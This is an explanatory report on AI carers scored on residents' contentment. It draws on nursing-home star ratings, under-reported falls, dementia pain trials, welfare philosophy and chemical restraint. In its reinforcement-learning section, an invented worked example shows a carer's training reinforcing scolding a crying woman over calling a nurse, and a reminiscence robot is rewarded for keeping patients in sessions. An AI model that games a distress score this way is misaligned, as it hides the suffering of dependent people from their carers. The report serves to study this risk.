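# When an AI carer is scored on contentment and learns to suppress distress

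## How care is scored and how an AI carer learns from a score

An AI carer is an AI system that talks to, monitors or physically assists a dependent person, or advises the staff who do. Developers train some of these systems on numerical scores, and the agencies and families who pay for the systems also judge them by scores. Some scores measure contentment by how calm a person looks, how satisfied she says she is and how rarely she complains. A person may score high because she is well, or because something has stopped her from showing that she is not.

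If a woman with dementia cries at about six most evenings in her nursing home, her carer, human or machine, might be scored only on the number of evenings per month on which she cries. That number could fall from 24 in March to 6 in June for several reasons. A nurse may have worked out that the woman's hip hurts by the end of the day and moved her painkiller to five o'clock. An aide may now sit with her over old photographs, which cheers her up although her hip still hurts. A doctor may have prescribed a sedative, so that she sleeps through the hour. She may have learned that she is scolded for crying, or the evening staff may have stopped recording it. All five explanations would produce the same score, but only in the first has anyone dealt with the pain.

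Telling the cases apart depends a good deal on who keeps the record. American nursing homes keep their own records, and they have the longest history of public care scores of any example in this report.

### The home assesses its own residents

The United States had 14,742 certified nursing homes with about 1.24 million residents in July 2025, according to *A Look at Nursing Facility Characteristics in 2025* (2025), a data note from the health-policy research organisation KFF. Nearly three-quarters of the homes are run for profit. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, is the main payer for 63% of residents. In 2022, 41.1% of residents had a dementia diagnosis, according to CDC's *Alzheimer Disease*, a page of national statistics.

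Many residents are recovering from surgery and soon go home. Long-stay residents, who have been in the home for 101 days or more, matter most here. *Quality measures for nursing homes*, on the federal Medicare site, describes them as people who usually cannot live at home or in the community. They depend on whoever is on shift. KFF estimates that the average resident gets 3.85 hours of nursing care a day, 2.3 of them from nurse aides, so for about twenty hours a day no nurse or aide is working on her behalf.

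The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, certifies these homes, pays many of their bills and publishes ratings of them. Much of its information about residents comes from the Minimum Data Set (MDS), a standard assessment that the home itself fills in. The federal regulation *§ 483.20 Resident assessment* (eCFR) requires the home to assess each resident within 14 days of admission, after any significant change in condition, and at least once a year, with a shorter review every three months. The assessment includes mood and behaviour, psychosocial well-being, diagnoses and medications. The assessor must observe and talk with the resident, and must also talk with direct-care staff on all shifts. A registered nurse signs to certify that the assessment is complete, each contributor certifies the accuracy of their own part, and the home sends the data to CMS within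 14 days.

Anyone who knowingly certifies a false statement faces a fine of up to $1,000 per assessment, and anyone who causes another person to do so faces up to $5,000, both before inflation adjustments. Clinical disagreement does not count as a false statement.

The national data on the woman who cries at six contain whatever her own home wrote about her. CMS's choice to rely on the homes is understandable, because the aide who washes and dresses a resident every morning knows more about her than an inspector who comes once a year.

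### From the assessment to the stars

CMS publishes a rating of one to five stars for each home on its Care Compare website, so that families can choose between homes. The overall rating draws on health inspections, staffing and quality measures, according to CMS's *State-Level Health Inspection Cut Point Table* (2026). Inspections count most, and CMS grades them on a curve within each state, giving five stars to the best tenth of homes and one star to the worst fifth.

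CMS's *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023) gives the arithmetic for combining the parts. CMS starts with the inspection stars. It adds a star if the staffing rating is five and subtracts one if it is one, then does the same with the quality-measure rating. A home with three inspection stars and a middling staffing rating is shown to the public as a four-star home if its quality measures earn five stars, or a two-star home if they earn one.

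That 2023 edition had fifteen quality measures, ten from the MDS and five from insurance claims. CMS has since changed several. A home earns points on each measure according to how it compares with all other homes in the country. On the share of long-stay residents who get antipsychotic drugs, for instance, the worst tenth of homes earned 15 points and the best tenth 150. That 135-point gap was wider than the whole four-star band of the separate long-stay rating, which ran from 664 to 755, so a single measure can matter a lot to a home's standing.

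A home with a good score may have to keep improving to hold its star rating, because CMS periodically raises the points needed for each star by half of the average improvement since it last set them. CMS did so again in July 2026, according to *CMS Updates Five-Star Technical User's Guide for July 2026 Refresh* from the industry's trade body, AHCA/NCAL, which warned that some homes would need better scores just to keep their stars.

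The current list in CMS's *Quality Measures* covers falls, pressure ulcers, infections, weight loss, restraints, several kinds of drug and depressive symptoms. The last of these comes closest to contentment, but no measure tracks whether residents are calm or satisfied. Complaints count through a home's inspection score. Substantiated findings from complaint investigations add points to that score, and a higher score means worse performance and can lower the home's star rating. The rating therefore rewards an absence of recorded problems, but doesn't directly reward contentment.

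### Proxy and gaming

A proxy is a quantity people measure because they cannot directly measure the thing they care about. Crying is a proxy for misery, and the falls a home reports are a proxy for the falls that happen. Gaming means improving the score without improving what it stands for.

Falls make a good test case because someone outside the home also records the serious ones. When a resident breaks a hip and goes to hospital, the hospital bills Medicare, the public insurance for older people. The inspector general of the US health department used those bills to check the homes' own reports. For the year to June 2023, it identified 42,864 falls that led to major injury and a hospital stay, according to slides from HHS OIG (2026), and then checked whether the homes had recorded them in the relevant MDS items. The homes had failed to report 43% of them (HHS OIG, *Nursing Homes Failed To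 Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*). Those with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to have reported the falls that the office checked. The Washington Times (2025) described a five-star home with a published rate of 1.3%, against a national average of 3.4%, that had reported only three of its serious falls.

HHS OIG notes that homes may have a disincentive to report events that lower their scores, and it found that for-profit and chain homes failed to report most often. This suggests that some omissions may have been deliberate. But low rates would be linked to poor reporting even if every omission were an honest mistake, because a home that leaves out falls will show a low rate whatever its reasons. Gaming, as the term is used here, requires only that a score improve by some route other than the intended one and that the improvement be worth something to somebody,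 so it can happen without bad faith. A machine can take such a route without anyone having planned it.

### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a dementia carer built on a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots.

At each turn the system receives an observation, which here is the conversation so far and notes on how the patient is behaving. It then takes an action, which is the next thing it says. From time to time it receives a reward, a number that training is meant to increase. The policy is the rule for choosing actions from observations. In a language model, billions of adjustable numbers encode the policy, and training nudges them so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely.

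Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used training method, nudges the system by comparing several of its attempts at the same situation. Each attempt $i$ earns a reward $R_i$, and the method computes an "advantage"

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, a measure of spread. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely.

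Suppose a developer trains an AI carer for the woman who cries at six, and the reward is minus one for each minute she cries. The woman would have to be simulated, since nobody can replay a real evening four times. The figures below are invented.

| What the carer does | Minutes of crying | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | −20 | −1.52 |
| Plays music | 12 | −12 | −0.17 |
| Asks where it hurts and calls a nurse | 8 | −8 | +0.51 |
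| Tells her that she is upsetting the others | 4 | −4 | +1.18 |

With these numbers, training strengthens the scolding more than twice as much as the call to the nurse. The calculation does not include her hip. The direction of learning depends entirely on which behaviour brings the number down. If the scolding had made her cry for longer, the same formula would have favoured calling the nurse, so the example does not show that a learning carer will turn out unkind. A designer who objects to scolding can subtract points for it, and the system will then learn from the new total, including any gaps in the definition of scolding.

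Rewarding the patient's actual well-being instead would be difficult. Song and colleagues state that her true welfare, including her distress and any underlying risk to her safety, is hidden from the carer, which has only her words and behaviour to go on. If the reward comes once, at the end of a conversation of eight to ten turns, it is also very hard to work out which turn earned it. Developers therefore like signals that arrive at every turn, such as visible distress. The same team rewards its carer partly for reducing the distress that a simulated patient displays. Whether a patient has stopped crying is clear within a minute, but the benefit of a better-timed painkiller might take a week to show.

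### AI carers in use, and the numbers attached to them

The best-known conversational companion is ElliQ, a tabletop robot from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics. An 88-year-old widower in Beacon, New York, has lived with one for about four years (Fortune, 2026). It greets him in the morning, asks him questions and plays games with him. ElliQ starts about thirty conversations a day and has thousands of users, according to *'She Makes Me Laugh'* (Small, 2026). Private customers pay a $250 enrolment fee and then $60 a month, but agencies for older people in New York, Florida, Michigan and elsewhere give it out free, according to AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*. The buyer is therefore often a government office rather than the user.

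Robots that do physical work are rarer. AP's *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes Robbie, a robot in Durham, New Hampshire, that rolls into a couple's living room several times a day and offers to start their exercises. AFP's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026) reports on a 1.2-metre robot in an Italian hospital that can bring a patient water or guide her to treatment. *How large is China's companion robot market?* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) describes robots in a Shenzhen nursing home that lead tai chi, recite poetry and play Chinese chess with residents.

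Monitoring systems attract less press. They watch for early signs of problems such as failing memory, unsteady movement and social isolation, according to West Health's *Aging Well with AI*. The report also proposes criteria for AI tools in elder care, listing lower overall cost first and the needs and wants of older adults last, though the order may not be meaningful. AARP, the American association for older people, says that AI tools in long-term care, including monitoring, are still largely in pilot stages. Care agents built on language models are at an even earlier stage. The one that Song and colleagues released is a practice partner for caregiving students and does not care for patients.

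ElliQ's main selling point is a reported 95% reduction in loneliness. This comes from a pilot with more than 800 people by the New York State Office for the Aging, and ICAA's *[ROBOPAL] ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023) reports that the office and the company would continue their partnership in light of such data. According to Small, the figure covers only people who used the device for at least 30 days, so it leaves out anyone who disliked it and gave up sooner. It is also unclear whether 95% of these users felt less lonely or their loneliness fell by 95%. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how much ElliQ would help a new user, though it may well help people, and the widower in Beacon seems glad of his.

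New York's figure helped to renew a product, but a score can also be used to train one. *Causal Reinforcement Learning based Agent-Patient Interaction with Clinical Domain Knowledge (2025)* gives the reward formula for a robot that leads reminiscence therapy, in which a person with dementia talks through old memories. The robot earns points for the person's responses, emotional state and freedom from confusion. It gets 15 more for working through all the memory prompts or reaching fifty rounds, and loses 200 if the session stops early. Training on this formula strongly pushes the robot's policy towards keeping the person in the session, and does so at every update, with no human decision in between.

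A score used to decide contract renewals affects a product more slowly than training does, and it works through people's decisions. ElliQ's software doesn't have to change when a state agency reads a report. But if an agency tries ten products and keeps the three with the calmest users, it selects the products that produced calm by whatever means, even if no developer trained for it. Renewal scores also affect decisions that training doesn't, such as which users to count and after how many days. A company that knows which measure won it the contract also has a strong incentive to include that measure in the reward for its next model.

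## Relieving, soothing, suppressing and concealing distress

The woman who cries at six has a painful hip. The pain makes her miserable, the misery makes her cry, and an aide notes the crying in her chart. Distress usually affects a score through a chain like this, from cause to feeling to expression to record, and a carer can lower the distress score by acting on any of the four.

Relieving distress means ending it by removing its cause. Soothing means making a person feel better while the cause remains. Suppressing distress means stopping its expression while the cause, and perhaps the feeling, remains. Concealing distress means keeping it out of the record after the person has expressed it. Every row of the table ends with the same six recorded evenings in June.

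| What the staff do | Pain in her hip | How she feels | Crying | Evenings recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move her painkiller to five o'clock (relieve) | Eased | Better | Rare | 6 |
| Sit with her over old photographs (soothe) | Unchanged | Better | Rare | 6 |
| Scold her (suppress) | Unchanged | Probably worse | Rare | 6 |
| Sedate her (suppress) | Unchanged | Hard to know | Rare | 6 |
| Stop writing it down (conceal) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Most evenings | 6 |

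The cause of distress here means whatever the woman would complain of if she could put it into words. She would say that her hip hurts, so the cause is the pain rather than the worn joint. A well-timed painkiller therefore relieves her for as long as it works, though a surgeon might say that the nurse has only soothed her because the painkiller does not mend the joint.

Distress can also have a cause outside the resident. Rollo, Kar and colleagues (2023), in *Should Antipsychotics' Risks Be Accepted by Clinicians on Behalf of Patients*, discuss a psychiatric ward for older people that has too few staff to calm patients by talking to them, and so relies more and more on drugs. They argue that drugging a patient to make her easier to manage masks the symptoms and does not fix the staff shortage.

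Many people are distressed for several reasons at once. If the woman is lonely as well as sore, the aide with the photographs relieves her loneliness and soothes her hip pain in the same half hour. Nobody can tell whether a carer is relieving, soothing, suppressing or concealing distress without knowing its cause.

Distress can also go unrecorded without anyone concealing it. The federal assessment of nursing home residents includes questions about pain over the past five days, which a person with poor short-term memory can't reliably answer. Resnick, McPherson and colleagues (2026), in *Pain Assessment in Nursing Home Residents Living with Dementia*, studied 156 residents of seven Maryland homes, all of whom had some sign of pain on record or were receiving treatment for it. Staff asked 133 of them the questions and found pain in 13%. The researchers watched the residents during an activity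 such as bathing or walking and found signs of pain in 27%. The gap may overstate what the staff missed, because moving a sore joint brings on pain and the two checks took place at different times. But of the 66 residents with the worst memory, the staff assessed only 14 by observation, the method the guidelines expect for them. The researchers suspect that staff asked questions instead because it was quicker.

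### Agitation and unmet needs

Agitation is the clinical word for restless, loud or aggressive behaviour in dementia. *Environmental Triggers of Specific Subtypes of Agitation in People With Dementia* gives the International Psychogeriatric Association's definition, which requires that the behaviour persist or recur for at least two weeks, seriously affect the person's relationships or daily life, and not be fully explained by another condition. Shouting caused entirely by a broken tooth would therefore not count as agitation, but in practice staff often use the word before anyone has checked for such a cause.

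The psychologist Jiska Cohen-Mansfield proposed that most agitation comes from unmet needs. *Digital biomarkers for early agitation detection in dementia* restates her view that people with advancing dementia become less able to tell others what they need or to get it themselves. For example, a thirsty person who can't ask for water or fetch it may shout. Boredom and loneliness are at least as prominent in this account as pain.

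Cohen-Mansfield's review, *Nonpharmacologic Interventions for Inappropriate Behaviors in Dementia*, lists two rival explanations for shouting. One is that residents learn to shout because it brings attention. The other is that dementia lowers a person's tolerance for noise and demands, so ordinary surroundings overwhelm them. Some versions of this second explanation add that tolerance falls during the day, which would fit a woman who cries at six in the evening quite well, whether or not her hip is sore.

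Each explanation leads to a different treatment. Staff who attribute her crying to an unmet need will look for the pain, while those who attribute it to low tolerance will turn off the television and postpone the bath until morning. Staff who think she has learned to cry will reward her for being quiet, as some studies in the review did. In one, a 70-year-old woman made less noise when her back was stroked as a reward. If she was in pain, the treatment may have taught her not to show it.

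Other studies in the review fit the unmet-needs account better. Agitation fell among 22 residents of an Alzheimer's unit when staff unlocked the door to the outdoor paths. After eight people got hearing aids, their caregivers reported fewer problems. An 81-year-old woman made less noise during music therapy in Italian than in English. These studies are small, and many had no comparison group, so they show that an unmet need can cause agitation but not how often it does.

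The British study *How do care home staff understand, manage and respond to agitation* argues that brain damage cannot be the whole explanation for agitation in dementia. Earlier research by the same team found clinically significant agitation in 45% of care home residents with moderate or severe dementia, but agitation did not rise steadily as dementia worsened. The argument seems right, though an uneven pattern could also arise if agitation depended on which part of the brain was damaged.

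Some care staff already work as if Cohen-Mansfield were right. The ethnography *Agitation near the end of life with dementia* describes staff who treat agitation as a puzzle and suggested causes including thirst, constipation, fear, noise and a change of routine. One of them said a resident "will not shout for just no reason". Elsewhere, staff treat the shouting rather than its cause. *Pain Assessment for Individuals with Advanced Dementia in Care Homes*, a systematic review, reports a study in which the most disturbed nursing home residents received more sedatives, while high pain scores did not lead to painkillers. The reviewers questioned the study's methods, including its choice of pain scale.

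### The Norwegian pain trial

The best-known test of whether treating a cause of agitation reduces it is *Efficacy of treating pain to reduce behavioural disturbances* (Husebo, Ballard and colleagues, 2011). The trial ran in 2009 and 2010 and enrolled 352 residents with moderate to severe dementia and marked agitation from 18 nursing homes in western Norway. It randomised whole units, 33 to pain treatment and 27 to usual care, because staff who had learned to spot pain couldn't be expected to ignore it in residents assigned to usual care.

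Treatment lasted eight weeks and followed four steps. Residents who were not already on painkillers began with paracetamol, up to 3 grams a day. The later steps were low-dose morphine, a buprenorphine patch and pregabalin, a drug for nerve pain. Residents already on treatment started at a later step, and those who had trouble swallowing started with the patch. Paracetamol was the treatment for 120 of the 175 treated residents.

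Nurses rated each resident on the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory, which scores 29 behaviours from 1 (absent) to 7 (several times an hour), for a total between 29 and 203. Residents needed at least 39 to enter the trial. After eight weeks the treated group's score had improved by 7.0 points more than the control group's (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 10.3), an advantage of 17%. Pain scores fell too. When the team withdrew the treatment, agitation in the treated group got worse again over the next four weeks.

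For comparison, Husebo and colleagues cite three trials of risperidone, an antipsychotic drug, in which the advantage over placebo on the same inventory was 3%, 13% and 18%. A programme consisting largely of paracetamol did about as well as the best of these. The comparison somewhat favours the painkillers, because the Norwegian control group received usual care without a placebo.

The trial's main weakness is that it had no placebo. The people collecting the ratings did not know which units were being treated, but the team accepts that this is hard to keep secret in a nursing home, and The Mental Elf, a website that appraises health research, advised caution for this reason. Some symptoms also improved in the control group, perhaps because of the extra attention. The team gave painkillers to everyone in the treated units, although only 59% of those residents had clinically relevant pain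 at the start. The palliative care doctor Claud Regnard objected to that approach in a letter to the BMJ, which Bonifer summarises in *Schmerztherapie bei Demenz*. He argued that painkillers carry risks, such as constipation from opioids, and should come at the end of the search for causes.

Another worry is that the painkillers worked by making people drowsy, since about a quarter of the treated residents took a drug that can sedate. But only three left the trial because of drowsiness and nausea, and the treated group did no worse than the controls on thinking or on everyday tasks such as dressing. The geriatrics blog GeriPal also called sedation an unlikely explanation, since most residents took only paracetamol.

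### Later trials

*The Interactive Relationship between Pain, Psychosis, and Agitation in People with Dementia* (Habiger, Flo and colleagues, 2016), a second analysis of the same residents, used a different inventory and again found that agitation fell with pain treatment. But irritability and disinhibition, which were linked to pain at the start, did not improve. Aggression did improve, although it had shown no link to pain at the start. If pain simply caused the behaviour, the symptoms most closely linked to it should have improved first. Habiger and colleagues call this a paradox and attribute it to the many causes of such symptoms.

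*Effects of a stepwise multidisciplinary intervention for challenging behavior in advanced dementia* (Pieper, Francke and colleagues, 2016) reports a Dutch trial that tested the search for causes more directly. Staff on some units learned to work through possible causes step by step, while staff on the other units had general training in dementia and pain. Among 288 residents, agitation was 4.07 points lower where staff had learned the steps, with an interval from 0.24 to 7.90, so the true benefit could be very small. The odds of a resident being on antidepressants fell by about two-thirds. Antipsychotic use also fell, but that drop could be due to chance. Since both groups of staff had training, extra attention is a less likely explanation here than in Norway.

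Paracetamol alone has done less well. In *Does paracetamol improve quality of life, discomfort, pain and neuropsychiatric symptoms*, van Dam, Achterberg and colleagues, including Husebo (2020), gave 95 Dutch residents paracetamol and a matching placebo for six weeks each, in random order. Neither staff nor researchers knew which was which. On a 100-point quality-of-life scale, residents gained 1.3 points on paracetamol and 1.5 on placebo. Pain, discomfort and agitation did not differ reliably either.

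This result does not overturn the Norwegian one. Van Dam and colleagues chose residents for their low quality of life rather than for pain, and only about a third had clinically relevant pain. They also excluded anyone already taking regular painkillers. Still, quality-of-life scores rose by 3.8 points in the first six weeks and fell slightly in the second six, whichever tablet residents took first. The extra attention that a trial brings may explain the rise, and it could have inflated the Norwegian results too.

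Two other studies suggest that painkillers are only part of the answer. *Long-Term Pain Treatment Did Not Improve Sleep in Nursing Home Patients* (Blytt, Husebo and colleagues, 2018) found no benefit to sleep in a placebo-controlled trial of 106 residents with dementia and depression. *Responsive Behaviors and Pain Management in Hospital Dementia Care* compares the Serial Trial Intervention, a programme for hospital patients, with earlier care. Under the programme, staff did not give more painkillers, but they moved and repositioned patients more and offered food and drink more often. The paper suggests that these simple measures did more good, though most of the patients were already on painkillers and had little pain.

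Together, the trials support looking for the cause of each resident's agitation more than they support giving everyone paracetamol. The gains are also modest. Most of the agitation in the Norwegian trial remained after eight weeks of treatment, so a carer who looks hard for a cause will often fail to find one, or find one she can't remove.

### Calm, apathy and sedation

A resident who shows none of the 29 behaviours on the Cohen-Mansfield inventory scores 29, the best possible result. She may be calm, apathetic or sedated. A calm person is awake, answers when someone speaks to her and would still protest if an aide hurt her. An apathetic person is awake but has lost interest in her surroundings. A sedated person shows less of everything, including pleasure, and usually does worse at everyday tasks, which is why it was useful to check dressing and thinking in the Norwegian trial.

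The inventory that Habiger and colleagues used covers twelve symptoms, including apathy. Staff rate how often each symptom occurs, from 1 to 4, and how severe it is, from 1 to 3, then multiply the two ratings. Suppose a man shouts every day with moderate severity, which scores 4 × 2 = 8, then stops shouting and stares at the wall all day. If the nurse rates his apathy as moderate, he still scores 8, and the total correctly shows no improvement. But severity depends on how much stress the symptom causes the patient, and a man staring at a wall doesn't look stressed, so a nurse might well rate his apathy as mild, which would lower his total to 4.

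### Would it return, and would she endorse it?

An observer may find it hard to tell whether an intervention has dealt with a person's distress or only quietened it. It helps to ask whether the distress would return if the intervention stopped, and whether the person, or someone speaking for her, would endorse the intervention knowing that the cause remained.

If the distress would not return, its cause has probably gone. If it would return, the cause is still there, and asking whether the person would endorse the result distinguishes wanted comfort from unwanted quiet.

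The woman who cries at six shows why both questions are necessary. Her crying would return if the nurse stopped the five o'clock painkiller, just as agitation got worse in Norway after the treatment ended. That doesn't count against the painkiller, because a worn hip needs treatment for as long as it hurts, and she would surely want that treatment. Her crying would also return if the aide put the photographs away. She might be glad of them on an evening when nothing else could be done for her hip, but much less glad if she knew that a nurse could have changed the time of her painkiller and hadn't. So whoever answers on her behalf has to know both that the cause remained and what the alternatives were.

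If we ask only whether distress would return, scolding can look like a cure. A woman who has learned that crying gets her into trouble may stay silent for weeks after the scolding stops. We can rule scolding out by also asking whether she would endorse it, because she would not. But neither question is enough to detect concealment, where the distress never stopped, so a second observer is needed to find out that it continues.

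A nurse changing a painful wound dressing might distract the patient by talking about their grandchildren or playing a favourite song. If the song stopped halfway through, the distress would return. But the procedure is necessary and over in ten minutes, and most patients would be grateful. The distraction would not be acceptable if the nurse could have given a painkiller beforehand and used the song to save herself the trouble. This is a real risk. According to the commentary *Even with regular use of an observational scale to assess pain*, nursing home staff who regularly scored residents' pain tended to distract them rather than give them painkillers.

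Many people would ask to be sedated if they were dying in pain that no other treatment could control, and some do so in advance, even though this looks like suppression because it stops the groaning without treating the disease. Rollo and colleagues accept that a patient's distress is itself a harm that doctors may properly treat with drugs, even when nobody is in physical danger. But it is hard to know how deep the sedation goes. A patient who is too drowsy to groan may still be in pain, which nobody who endorsed the sedation would have intended.

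When a device rocks a crying infant, it soon becomes clear whether her distress will return. A tired baby falls asleep, and a hungry one starts crying again during the rocking or soon after it stops. Endorsement is harder to establish, because the infant has no view and the parents who speak for her also want to sleep. They may judge well, but their own relief is part of what they are judging. Rollo and colleagues raise the same problem about hospital wards, where doctors have to distinguish the patient's distress from the caregiver's.

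A comforting lie is harder to judge. A widow with dementia asks where her husband is, and an aide tells her that he is at work. She asks again within the hour, so the cause of her distress remains. Asking whether she endorses the lie would mean telling her the truth, and she would grieve as if for the first time. Someone else has to answer for her. Her daughter could consider what her mother would have said ten years ago, when she may have hated being lied to, or what is best for her mother now. The test does not specify which of these counts, and people who love the same parent disagree about it.

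A robot seal that moves and coos when a resident strokes it raises some of the same difficulty. If she knows it is a machine and likes it anyway, she can endorse it as she would a cushion or a cat, but if she believes it is alive, her comfort may depend on the mistake. The seal relieves her distress if she wanted something soft to hold. If she wanted her family, it soothes her and could make her loneliness easier for everyone else to overlook.

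Residents could also judge such devices as a group, before anyone needs them. *In the hands of machines* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) proposes deliberation that involves older people as a test of whether using robots in their care is ethical. This would help with the seal, since people could say in advance whether they would mind being fooled. It would not help the infant or settle whether the widow's earlier views should bind her now.

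### Whether contentment is welfare

Soothing makes a person feel better. For hedonists, nothing else matters, because they think a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. A hedonist would object to the photographs or the seal only if they delayed something that would make the person feel even better. But hedonism does not support scoring people by how content they seem, because pleasure is a feeling, and the woman who has been scolded into silence has none. Hedonists and their critics agree that suppressing or concealing her distress does her no good unless she also stops feeling it.

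The disagreement is about people who really are happy. Sparrow (2015), in *Robots in aged care*, imagines a windowless nursing home with no human staff. The beds lift and turn the residents, machines bathe them, doctors in a distant call centre treat them through a robot, and relatives visit by screen. The residents chat and laugh with robot companions. Nobody from outside has entered the building for five years. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, doubts that many people would be happy there. He grants for the sake of argument that they would be, and even that they might be happier than in a present-day home with stressed and sometimes curt staff, but he still thinks they would be badly off.

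His case against hedonism starts from a cruder example, in which staff strap residents to their beds and keep them in constant ecstasy on morphine. Almost everyone would call that bad care. A hedonist can reply that our reaction draws on what we know about morphine, which harms people and becomes less effective over time, and that we might object less if the pleasure were harmless and lasting. Many people would still recoil, but it is hard to tell how much of their reaction is about welfare.

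Sparrow also rejects the view that what matters is getting what one wants. The view does explain why a man whose friends only pretend to like him is worse off than he thinks, since he wanted friends and does not have them. But some wants are trivial, such as wanting nothing in life but a large collection of bottle tops. People also adjust their wants to what they can get, which the social theorist Jon Elster called adaptive preference. A resident who has asked every day for a month to go outside, and has never gone, may stop wanting to. If we judge by satisfied wants, she is then better off, although nobody has taken her outside.

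Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, whom Sparrow cites, would judge a resident's situation by what she is able to do and be. By that standard, a resident who can go into the garden but prefers to stay in is better off than one who has stopped asking because the door is locked. About 22 residents in Cohen-Mansfield's review grew less agitated when staff unlocked a door, so at least some people in locked units have not adapted to being locked in.

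Adaptive preferences also complicate the question of endorsement. A woman who expects very little may sincerely endorse a sedative she would have refused a year earlier. Yet it would be wrong to dismiss every preference that has changed with circumstances. A man who can no longer walk and comes to love chess has adapted too, and most people would say he has done well. Without some view about which losses a carer could have prevented, it is hard to say how he differs from the woman who stopped asking for the garden.

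Sparrow relies instead on a list of things that are good for a person whether or not she feels their absence, including health, friendship and freedom from pain. His argument depends on two items on the list, recognition and respect. Recognition is having relationships with people who acknowledge one as a particular person and a valued member of the community. Respect is having one's aims count equally with everyone else's. He argues that both exist only between human beings. A robot has no inner life and none of the vulnerability that people share, so it can imitate recognition convincingly but cannot provide it. The residents therefore lack both goods, even if they never notice.

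The last step is the most open to doubt. Sparrow holds that even a person with severe dementia has a better life when these relationships are real, whether or not she is aware of them. If she can't tell a robot from an aide, and would be equally cheerful with either, a hedonist will ask what she has lost. Sparrow can answer that someone whose friends secretly despise her has also lost something. But that person cared about having real friends rather than false ones, and it is less clear that someone who can no longer understand the difference still has an interest in having them.

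Sparrow answers some more practical objections from roboticists. They say their robots will keep people out of institutions, but he replies that a person alone at home with machines is no less isolated. They also say robots will work alongside human carers. Sparrow thinks this is naive, because for-profit homes are under pressure to cut costs and won't need to pay an aide for any task a robot can do. A regulator could prove this prediction wrong by requiring a minimum of human contact.

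The third objection is that some people would choose a robot, for instance to bathe them without embarrassment. Sparrow finds some force in this, and accepts that other people can show a resident respect by honouring her choice, even though the robot cannot. But he thinks that she would still lose recognition, and that people choose from what is on offer. If governments spend money on robots instead of better wages for care workers, residents may be left to choose between a robot and nobody, and they will then choose the robot and adapt to it. He warns against using their contentment as an excuse for never having offered anything better. This is a good argument for offering residents more human care, but a weaker one for refusing a robot to a woman who wants one now, if no aide is coming either way.

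## Chemical restraint in nursing homes

A sedative could stop the woman who cries at six from crying without anyone finding out about her hip. American law calls a drug a chemical restraint when it is given for discipline or staff convenience and isn't needed to treat a medical symptom. Most of the dispute is about antipsychotics, which doctors use mainly for schizophrenia and which also sedate. Nursing homes have given them to residents with dementia for about half a century, and for most of that time federal law has forbidden using them for convenience.

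### The 1987 law

*A Study of Antipsychotic Drug Use in Nursing Homes* (Ray, Federspiel and Schaffner, 1980) examined the records of 5,902 older Medicaid patients in Tennessee. In one year, 43% of them received an antipsychotic. Doctors with many nursing-home patients prescribed more of the drugs per patient than doctors with few, and differences in how ill their patients were seem unlikely to explain this. In 1986 an Institute of Medicine committee reported that care in many certified homes was very poor and called for stronger federal standards.

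Congress passed new standards the next year in the Nursing Home Reform Act, part of the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1987 (OBRA 87). The text, which appears in the Social Security Administration's *Requirements for, and Assuring Quality of Care in, Skilled Nursing Facilities*, gives every resident the right to be free from chemical restraint. A home may restrain a resident only to keep her or other residents physically safe and, except in emergencies, only with a doctor's written order stating for how long and in what circumstances. Psychiatric drugs must be part of a written plan to treat particular symptoms, and an outside consultant must review the plan at least once a year.

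CMS's *State Operations Manual* (2025) tells inspectors how to recognise when a drug is used for staff convenience. A drug counts as a restraint if a resident has no medical symptom that requires it and it subdues her or makes her less work to look after, even if staff did not intend this. It also counts if staff should have tried something safer first. In one example, a resident resists her bath and pinches the staff, who drug her before the next one without asking why she resists. CMS treats this as discipline. The manual lists apathy and withdrawal alongside crying and hitting as possible signs of an unmet need, so an inspector who follows it should not assume that a silent resident is content.

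*Changes in Antipsychotic Drug Use in Nursing Homes During Implementation of the OBRA-87 Regulations* (Shorr, Fought and Ray, 1994) found that antipsychotic use in Tennessee nursing homes fell 27% as the regulations came into force. But nationally, the share of residents on antipsychotics later rose, from 16% in 1995 to 19.4% in 1999, according to *Psychotropic Drug Use in Nursing Homes* (HHS OIG, 2001).

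A new generation of antipsychotics, including risperidone and olanzapine, had reached the market in the 1990s. They caused fewer adverse reactions than the older drugs, which probably made doctors more willing to prescribe them. HHS OIG also noted that the share of residents with psychiatric disorders other than dementia had risen from 13% to 16% in a few years. Manufacturers were also marketing the drugs aggressively. Levinson (2011), writing as inspector general in *Overmedication of Nursing Home Patients Troubling*, reported that Eli Lilly had pleaded guilty to illegally marketing olanzapine, including to doctors who treated nursing home patients. Three other companies had settled similar allegations. A lawyer from the Center for Medicare Advocacy told the Senate in 2011 that the declining use of physical restraints was another reason for antipsychotic use. If she was right, some homes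 had responded to the 1987 law by medicating residents they would previously have physically restrained.

### What antipsychotics do for people with dementia

The best-known trial is CATIE-AD, which Schneider, Tariot and colleagues (2006) report in *Effectiveness of Atypical Antipsychotic Drugs in Patients with Alzheimer's Disease*. They enrolled 421 people who lived outside nursing homes and had psychosis, aggression or agitation. Each received olanzapine, quetiapine, risperidone or a placebo for up to 36 weeks. The main outcome was the time until a patient stopped treatment for any reason, which combines benefit and harm in one number.

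By that measure the drugs did no better than the placebo. Half the patients on placebo had stopped within 8.0 weeks, compared with 5.3 to 8.1 weeks for the three drugs. Olanzapine and risperidone did have some effect, since patients taking them went longer before stopping because the treatment wasn't working. But between 16% and 24% of patients on the drugs stopped because of side effects, compared with 5% on placebo.

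Later evidence supports a small benefit. Mühlbauer, Möhler and colleagues (2021) pooled the trials in a Cochrane review, *Antipsychotics for agitation and psychosis in people with Alzheimer's disease and vascular dementia*. The newer drugs reduced agitation by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The average patient on one would be calmer than about 58% of patients on placebo, compared with 50% if the drug had no effect. The effect on psychosis was smaller.

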